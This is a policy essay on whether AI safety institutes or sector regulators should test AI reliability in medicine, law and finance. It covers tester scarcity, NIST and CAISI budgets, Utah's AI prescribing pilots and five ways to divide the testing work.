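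Counting posts can also mislead, because some staff are much harder to replace than others. Losing the only specialist in biological weapons might halt a whole area of testing, but the loss of a statistician might hardly matter if a university could supply another. The plan is most plausible when the new money arrives before anyone moves, the people who move are the easiest to replace, and the institute starts with a small project. If 2 of 50 testers move, one or two good hires could provide the rise of about 4% needed to make up for them.

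This argument is about whether sector work harms frontier testing. Someone who also cares about drug doses and pension advice could accept some loss of frontier capacity if patients and savers gained enough.

### Whose time sector work would take

Much of the labour in sector work would come from doctors and lawyers who would never have tested a model for cyberattacks, so hiring them would not take them away from frontier testing. They are expensive, and hospitals may be short of doctors. The attorneys' work on the US legal benchmark described earlier came to roughly one person-year, and the health standard in ten languages would take about seven.

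Sector work and frontier work compete for the people who design tests, check automated graders, build the software and analyse the results. These specialists would probably be a minority of the people working on a sector standard, but every project needs some of them. To protect its frontier work, an institute could limit the time they spend on sector projects, rather than the number of projects or the total cost.

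Sector work makes little use of some of the most expensive resources that frontier-risk work needs. Testing whether a public chatbot answers questions about asthma correctly doesn't require computers secured against foreign spies, or staff with security clearance, who can be slow to recruit. Patients' records do need careful protection, but hospitals already have systems for that.

A government could also assign sector work and frontier testing to separate staff, as NIST does with its Information Technology Laboratory and CAISI. If the laboratory wrote a medical standard, it would not take up the time of CAISI's testers, although the laboratory and CAISI would still compete for the same recruits. Based on figures from NIST's budget office, about $45 million of the $56 million for AI in 2026 was for work outside CAISI. The president's budget request would leave that amount unchanged and give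 CAISI the entire increase in AI funding.

There is less evidence that sector work will pay for itself. The House Appropriations Committee backs NIST's work on "sector-specific standards", including for AI agents, but specifies no funding for it. It also directs NIST to fund a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips from CAISI's $15 million. The committee wants a voluntary framework for AI security and guidance on open-source models, both within 180 days, as well as resources for small businesses. These tasks may all be sensible, but they show how easily a technical body can acquire work without the money to do it.

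NIST as a whole could also have less money. The House Science Committee reports that the president asked to cut its budget by more than half, to $854 million. Most of the cut would come from ending one-off projects and a programme for small manufacturers, but funding for NIST's laboratory programmes would also fall, from $844 million to $729 million. If the budget shrinks, a new health programme might well have to take money from an existing one.

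Congress could avoid this by giving the sector programme its own budget line, or a health department that wanted the standard could pay for it. An institute could also charge companies for testing their products, but it would then depend on money from the firms it judges. Hospitals and banks might eventually persuade lawmakers to give the institute more money, but a director who gave up testers today in the hope of a larger budget in three years would be taking a considerable risk.

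Leadership attention is harder to expand than a budget, because an institute has only one or two people at the top. The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would include CAISI's director in White House discussions of AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, the director would also be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior security officials. A director with these duties would have trouble giving proper attention to a dispute about how a chatbot should describe a statin's side effects. A deputy could handle most such disputes, but the most serious would still reach the director.

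Sector work is not the only work that uses scarce testers. The president's requested increase for CAISI includes $5 million to study frontier models and publish evaluations of them, with the aim of promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". That is half of what Congress allowed CAISI for all its work in 2026. Some of this money may pay for tests of severe risks, but checking whether a model repeats a foreign government's opinions takes testers' time, just as checking drug doses does. Someone who opposes medical standards because testers are scarce should also object to testing models for foreign governments' opinions, unless they think that testing matters much more for security.

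### Who gains from a narrow remit

Developers have a commercial interest in keeping institutes to frontier risks. Most frontier test results stay confidential, but an official test of health advice could embarrass a developer in front of millions of customers, and a published error rate might help an injured patient sue. A developer may have good reasons to ask for a narrow remit, but that remit would also keep the government from publishing information that could hurt its sales.

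AI companies have commercial reasons both to oppose sector work and to support it. Frontier tests can delay a release, which may cost a developer more than a poor score for medical accuracy. A company with an unusually accurate product would welcome an official test that proved it. Small firms that build products for hospitals might also want one, because they lack the reputation of OpenAI or Google and could use a good result to win customers.

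The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would require the director to consult developers before publishing any standards, guidelines or best practices, but would not require consultation with patients, hospitals or banks. This makes sense for a standard on model theft, because developers know most about the problem, but for a standard on medical advice it would favour the companies whose products are being assessed.

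Security agencies would also benefit if the institutes kept to frontier risks, because they would get a larger share of the testers' time. Private companies that sell evaluations would face less competition from free official ones. The institutes' staff may prefer frontier work, which is more prestigious and probably closer to what drew many of them to government. These interests don't make the argument from scarcity wrong.

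A developer's motives are easier to judge if we know whether it would accept accuracy standards from other public bodies. Its concern about scarce testers is believable if it wants institutes to concentrate on catastrophes but would accept such standards from a medicines regulator. If it opposes them from every public body, the shortage of frontier testers cannot be its main reason.

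## Whether sector regulators should do the work instead, and how it could be divided

A medicines regulator already has much of what an AI safety institute would need to set a medical standard. It can keep a dangerous product off the market, it employs people who know what a wrong dose does to a patient, and manufacturers must tell it when their products hurt someone. If regulators like this could also test AI well, governments would have little reason to give the job to an institute.

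### What regulators have that institutes lack

Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot tells people taking the blood thinner warfarin that they can safely take ibuprofen, when the combination can cause serious bleeding. An institute could publish the finding or warn the maker. A regulator with power over the product could require the maker to fix it or stop selling it. The maker would know this before the test, so it would have a reason to look for such errors itself.

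Professional knowledge matters most in deciding how reliable a system must be to pass. Medicines regulators routinely decide how much risk patients should bear, so they can compare a chatbot's risks with those of products they already allow. An AI safety institute would have no such decisions of its own to use for comparison.

Regulators also hear about failures after release. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Britain have had to monitor their products, investigate and report serious problems, and tell customers about fixes, according to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). These reports supply some of the evidence from real use that model tests lack, but they miss many failures. For example, someone who takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice and starts bleeding a week later may never connect the bleeding to the advice.

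When one body sets and enforces a pass level, patients and legislators also know whom to hold responsible if the level was too low. If an institute set the level and a regulator enforced it, each could blame the other.

### Medicine

The MHRA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both start from what the maker intends a product to do. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device, and its maker must produce more evidence before selling it if errors could do more harm. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also considers whether a technology is useful enough for the National Health Service to fund.

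These systems developed around products that stay the same. The FDA can now agree in advance to a plan for changing a product, so the maker doesn't have to submit a new application for each change. This suits a company that retrains its own scan-reading software, but it works less well for a chatbot built on another company's model. If that company replaces the model every few months, the chatbot's maker may not know what has changed.

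Britain is considering a broader reform. A national commission on medical AI called for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026, and 73% of the 761 respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People with complaints are probably more likely to respond, so the figure is a poor guide to wider opinion.

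The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) set out the commission's recommendations in September. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that its members thought existing approaches suited products that are "more static". They proposed a staged rollout of new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* adds that the public would also get access to safety information. If the government accepts all this, the MHRA will have most of the legal framework that a reliability standard needs, but it will still need people who can test the products.

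### Law

Legal regulators are much further behind. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned a review of the standards that apply to AI tools giving legal help directly to the public. o-x.ai's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026) examined 234 documents from 70 organisations in eight jurisdictions. Of these, 58% were guidance and 8% were binding regulation. Legal regulators had produced 12 of the documents, and consumer and advice bodies only four. The reviewers sorted the material with an AI tool, so the exact counts may be off, but a few misclassified documents are unlikely to change the broad pattern.

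The underlying problem is that legal regulation applies to lawyers and firms. A client whose solicitor uses an AI tool is protected by the solicitor's professional duties, but someone who puts the same question to the same tool at home is not. The reviewers call this the "gatekeeper gap". Legal regulators have no powers over consumer AI products from companies they do not regulate. Even if an institute gave them an excellent test of eviction advice, they could not make those companies take it.

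Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic partly fill the gap with their own usage policies, which they can change at any time. Coverage is weakest on how a tool should recognise a vulnerable user, and also thin on when it should refer someone to a human adviser. A test that graded only legal answers would not cover either.

A strict pass level could hurt people too. The reviewers cite an estimate that 32% of adults in England and Wales have a legal problem for which they get inadequate, late or no professional help. A tool that is right nine times in ten may be much better than nothing for someone who would otherwise miss a deadline they didn't know about. Whoever sets the level has to know both how a good solicitor would have answered and what people would do without the product.

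### Finance

British finance has two main regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers, and the Bank of England, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers. A bank chatbot that gives a saver wrong advice about a pension is mainly a matter for the FCA. If dozens of banks rely on one model to assess loans and it makes the same mistake at all of them, the problem also falls to the Bank of England.

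The FCA has chosen to work alongside firms. According to the law firm Ashurst, it was launching a second group of firms in its AI Live Testing programme in 2026, continuing a "Supercharged Sandbox" for experiments, and awaiting a review of how advanced AI could reshape retail finance by 2030. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* describes the FCA as issuing guidance and discussing good practice while steering away from enforcement. *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026) answered a letter in which three ministers had raised AI-driven innovation in financial services.

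Finance needs a special AI standard less than law does, because its general duties are strong. Firms must aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and named senior managers are accountable for their areas. These duties still apply when a bank replaces a clerk with a chatbot. But a manager who has to show that the chatbot was good enough needs a sound way to measure its performance, which the general duties don't provide.

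### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, a government AI office and a professional regulator share the work. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can set aside a state rule for one product for a limited time, but only if the agency that regulates the field also signs. For medical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

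On 5 October 2026, under one of these agreements, Nolla Health began letting AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*) and upload photographs of their faces. The system can choose only from approved skin treatments and cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

In Utah's pilot, doctors check the AI's prescriptions in stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts this stage at roughly the next 500 patients. After that, doctors review a sample each week.

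The state's general account differs somewhat. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent doctors approve each prescription at first, and later reviews are weekly and then monthly, with samples of at least 10%. A pilot can apply to leave the first stage only if the doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no "hard stops", the cases it must refuse or pass to a human.

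Even if doctors found no dangerous prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still be about 3%. If they found none in the next 500 either, the upper bound would fall to about 0.5%, or one in 200. That may be tolerable for acne creams, where a poor choice mostly irritates the skin, but it would be far too high for warfarin. Doctors would catch less once they moved to checking only a sample. If 5 of 5,000 prescriptions were dangerous and doctors checked a random 10%, they would have only a 41% chance of seeing any of the five. The state therefore also requires companies to report severe harm within 24 hours, and such a report returns the product to full human review.

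Whether the AI in an earlier Utah pilot would pass a 95% rule depends on how doctors' agreement is defined. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, the share approved by at least one doctor rose to 97%.

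Doctronic's own doctors supplied these data, though the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also thought the AI had been "overly cautious" in 31% of the cases it refused to renew and passed to a human, and one of the founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might save patients time, but it could also let through more renewals that a doctor should have stopped. Setting a pass level involves deciding how to balance the two.

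Utah has since tightened its rule for leaving the first stage. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medicines. Under the original rule, hundreds of easy renewals for blood pressure pills could have qualified a few untested psychiatric drugs for the next stage.

The office and the medical profession sometimes disagreed. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned of only after its launch. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials refused because doctors were still checking every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. The two sides later set up a joint working group. Anyone designing a similar arrangement should allow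 for both sides' leanings. A board that licenses doctors may be slow to welcome a product that takes over some of their work, and one of the AI office's objectives is to foster innovation.

The Nolla agreement is unusually clear about responsibility. The company may not disclaim liability for medical harm, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says the deal is not an "endorsement or approval" by the state. Within days, though, news reports described it as regulatory approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor, pointed out to ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. Federal law determines separately whether the app is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission.

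The staged method works because each prescription is a separate decision that a doctor can look up and judge. A medication chatbot might exchange twenty messages with a patient and fail to ask an important safety question. Reviewing that conversation would take much longer, and no company could have doctors approve every answer from a popular chatbot.

### Too few testers, and the same tests again

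Many regulators lack people who understand AI. ABHI, a trade body for health technology companies, told the MHRA that the regulator needed to build its workforce to regulate AI devices well. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) contrasted £10 million to improve existing regulators' abilities with £400 million for the British AI safety institute until the end of the decade. Ministers could move money to narrow the funding gap, but if the MHRA, the FCA and the legal regulators all started hiring AI testers, they would compete with the institute for the same scarce people.

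Sector regulators might also repeat one another's work. A single AI agent can fall under data protection, financial and online safety rules at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). In 2021 the government admitted that leaving AI to sector regulators could lead to overlapping and contradictory demands (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Four of the regulators had already formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) to avoid some of these problems. The DRCF now reports concern about firms' heavy reliance on a few model providers, so three regulators testing different products could well be testing the same model.

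Dividing the work among sector regulators would duplicate some of it. Each regulator would need software to run thousands of conversations, a check on its automated graders and a way to notice when a developer has changed the model. Building all of that three times would waste the time of the people who are hardest to hire. But most of the cost is in writing and grading the expert cases, and a case about a drug interaction can't be reused to test advice on an eviction notice. techUK, an industry body, has asked for a more centralised, "once-assessed" approach to medical AI. That makes sense for the shared checks, but less so for a hospital product that may work differently with another hospital's records and staff.

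### Assistants that fall between the rules

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT raise the hardest objection for supporters of sector regulators. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) summarises an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO of how English law would treat four imagined cases. One assistant fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse, another makes poor financial decisions for its user, a third gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims, and the fourth gradually pushes a user's politics towards intolerance. In all four, the analysts struggled to find an effective way for the person harmed to get redress.

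Medical device law shows why, because an assistant counts as a medical device in Britain only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. If the maker sells it for "wellbeing or emotional support", it probably doesn't count. Smakman calls such protection all-or-nothing, because a product faces the full set of duties if it crosses the threshold and none otherwise.

Three products built on the same model could all wrongly tell a user on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. If one is advertised as a medication adviser, another as a wellness companion, and the third as a general assistant with a note that it does not give medical advice, the MHRA has clear authority only over the first. Because its authority depends on how products are advertised, companies may be discouraged from testing medical accuracy and advertising the results, which brings them closer to being regulated than relying on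 a disclaimer does. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Regulating Digital Mental Health Technologies* describes the same gap for mental health apps that are not medical devices.

Parliament could replace the test of intended purpose with one of foreseeable use. Developers know that millions of people ask general assistants about their health, so these products would then come under the MHRA. But the agency would have to oversee products that people mostly use for other things, and it might have to assess a new coding model because some users would ask it about antibiotics. A narrower duty that covered only the health answers of widely used assistants would be easier to enforce.

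An AI safety institute has an advantage here because it can test any public chatbot, whatever purpose the maker states. Publishing the error rate could also help in court. A user who sues must show that the developer fell below the required standard of care, and Smakman notes that nobody has properly defined that standard for such products. A published test would give a judge a benchmark for the developer's conduct, though a lenient test might protect a careless developer.

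### Five ways to divide the work

Suppose a British company uses another company's model to build and sell a chatbot that tells adults whether they can combine two medicines and what to do after a missed dose. The chatbot's maker states this medical purpose, so the MHRA treats the chatbot as a medical device. In every arrangement below, the maker is responsible to patients for the harm its product does. The last column of the table shows who else is accountable if a dangerous product passes.

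| Arrangement | Writes the method | Runs the test | Sets the pass level | Answers for a bad test or level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute lends tools and staff | Regulator, with borrowed testers | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
| Hub with sector partners | Hub and partners together | Hospitals and universities | Regulator, on the hub's advice | Unclear unless a contract names someone |
| Separately funded sector branch | Branch of the institute | Branch | Regulator, or the branch where no regulator exists | Institute for the test; whoever set the level for the level |
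| Sister standards body | Committee of the standards body | Makers or laboratories | Regulator, if it adopts the standard | Standards body for the method; regulator for the level |
| Accredited private testers | Institute or standards body | Private firms | Regulator | Testing firm for careless work; regulator for the level |

A national safety institute could lend sector regulators its tools and staff. The Tony Blair Institute proposed a similar arrangement for the British institute, which would remain a technical body with no power to regulate. Regulators could draw on its tools and information as a "common regulatory capacity". For the medication chatbot, MHRA pharmacists would write the test cases, while two testers on loan from the institute set up the software and checked the automated grader. This arrangement costs little and leaves the decision about risk with the regulator, which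 has the legal powers.

Lending testers to a regulator fails if the institute calls them back too soon. A new model with alarming hacking skills might appear in the same month that the maker of a medical chatbot switches to a different model, and the MHRA would have a test that none of its staff could run again. A loan should last until the regulator's own staff can do the testing themselves. Confidentiality is another problem, because the institute may have learned of a flaw from a developer in confidence. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the safety institute to have a legal mandate to share such information with regulators, the opposite of the confidentiality rule in the draft American law.

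A national institute could act as a hub and share the testing with partners, as India's already does. In Britain, a hospital in Leicester might test the chatbot's advice in Gujarati while a university in Cardiff tested it in Welsh, and the hub would combine the results. Local partners know how their patients describe a missed dose. But one partner might count every wrong answer as an error while the other counted only those that could put someone in hospital. They could then report error rates of 9% and 1% for the same chatbot, and the MHRA could not base a pass level on either. The hub needs the authority to impose one method, and money to repeat the tests after a partner's grant ends.

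The institute could run a health branch with its own budget and pharmacists. Its staff would work beside the frontier testers, so the two groups could easily share tools and advice. A separate budget protects frontier work in principle, but in a crisis a director may still move the branch's best engineers, and the medication tests would lapse.

The branch could also end up choosing the pass level by default. If it published a score of 98% and called that "good", the MHRA would find it awkward to demand 99.5%. A technical body would then have decided how many patients may get dangerous advice, without being given that job. The branch would reduce this problem by publishing the error rate and the harm each error could do, without judging whether the result is good enough.

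A government can give reliability work to a **sister standards body**, roughly as NIST keeps its Information Technology Laboratory separate from CAISI. A dispute over the medication chatbot would then be less likely to harm the institute's talks with developers about access to new models. But setting standards this way would be slower. If a committee took two years to agree, the company behind the chatbot might have replaced its model several times, so the standard would have to describe how to test any version.

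Makers may also dominate the committee, because they can afford to send people. Among the documents o-x.ai reviewed, industry associations produced 44 and consumer and advice bodies produced four. A committee of makers might decide that the warfarin answer was not a harmful error if the chatbot added "ask your pharmacist". In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a remedy for a planned frontier AI body that would work here too. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the specifications, but companies could help fund the shared testing tools.

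**Using accredited private testers** would be the least novel arrangement, because private bodies already assess higher-risk medical devices in Britain. It can also grow with demand, which matters if hundreds of companies sell medication chatbots. In Utah, new proposals will go to outside evaluators approved by the state's AI office.

A tester may be lenient because the maker pays it and can take its business elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose fees came from the companies they rated. The MHRA could assign testers itself and repeat a few of their tests, though it would need some testers of its own to do that. A certificate can also go out of date when the product changes, so Nguyen and colleagues would certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single result. For the chatbot, the certificate would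 cover how the maker retests after each model change and how quickly it can withdraw a bad version.

The best choice depends on what powers and staff a field's regulator already has. In medicine, the MHRA has powers but lacks testers, so the institute could soon start lending it staff, and private firms could take over routine tests as the number of products grew. The FCA could use similar help to check whether a bank's evidence about its chatbot is sound. Lending testers to a legal regulator would achieve much less, because the regulator has no power over the company selling AI advice to the public. A standards body or a branch of the institute could still publish a test method for advice charities and courts to use while Parliament decided whether to close that gap in regulation.

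All of this assumes that the maker says it is selling medical advice. If a general-purpose assistant gives the same answer about warfarin, how often it does so could still be measured under any of the five arrangements, but the MHRA might have no power to make the developer meet a pass level. The developer might improve the assistant anyway to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit, but if it didn't, only a change in the law would force it to.
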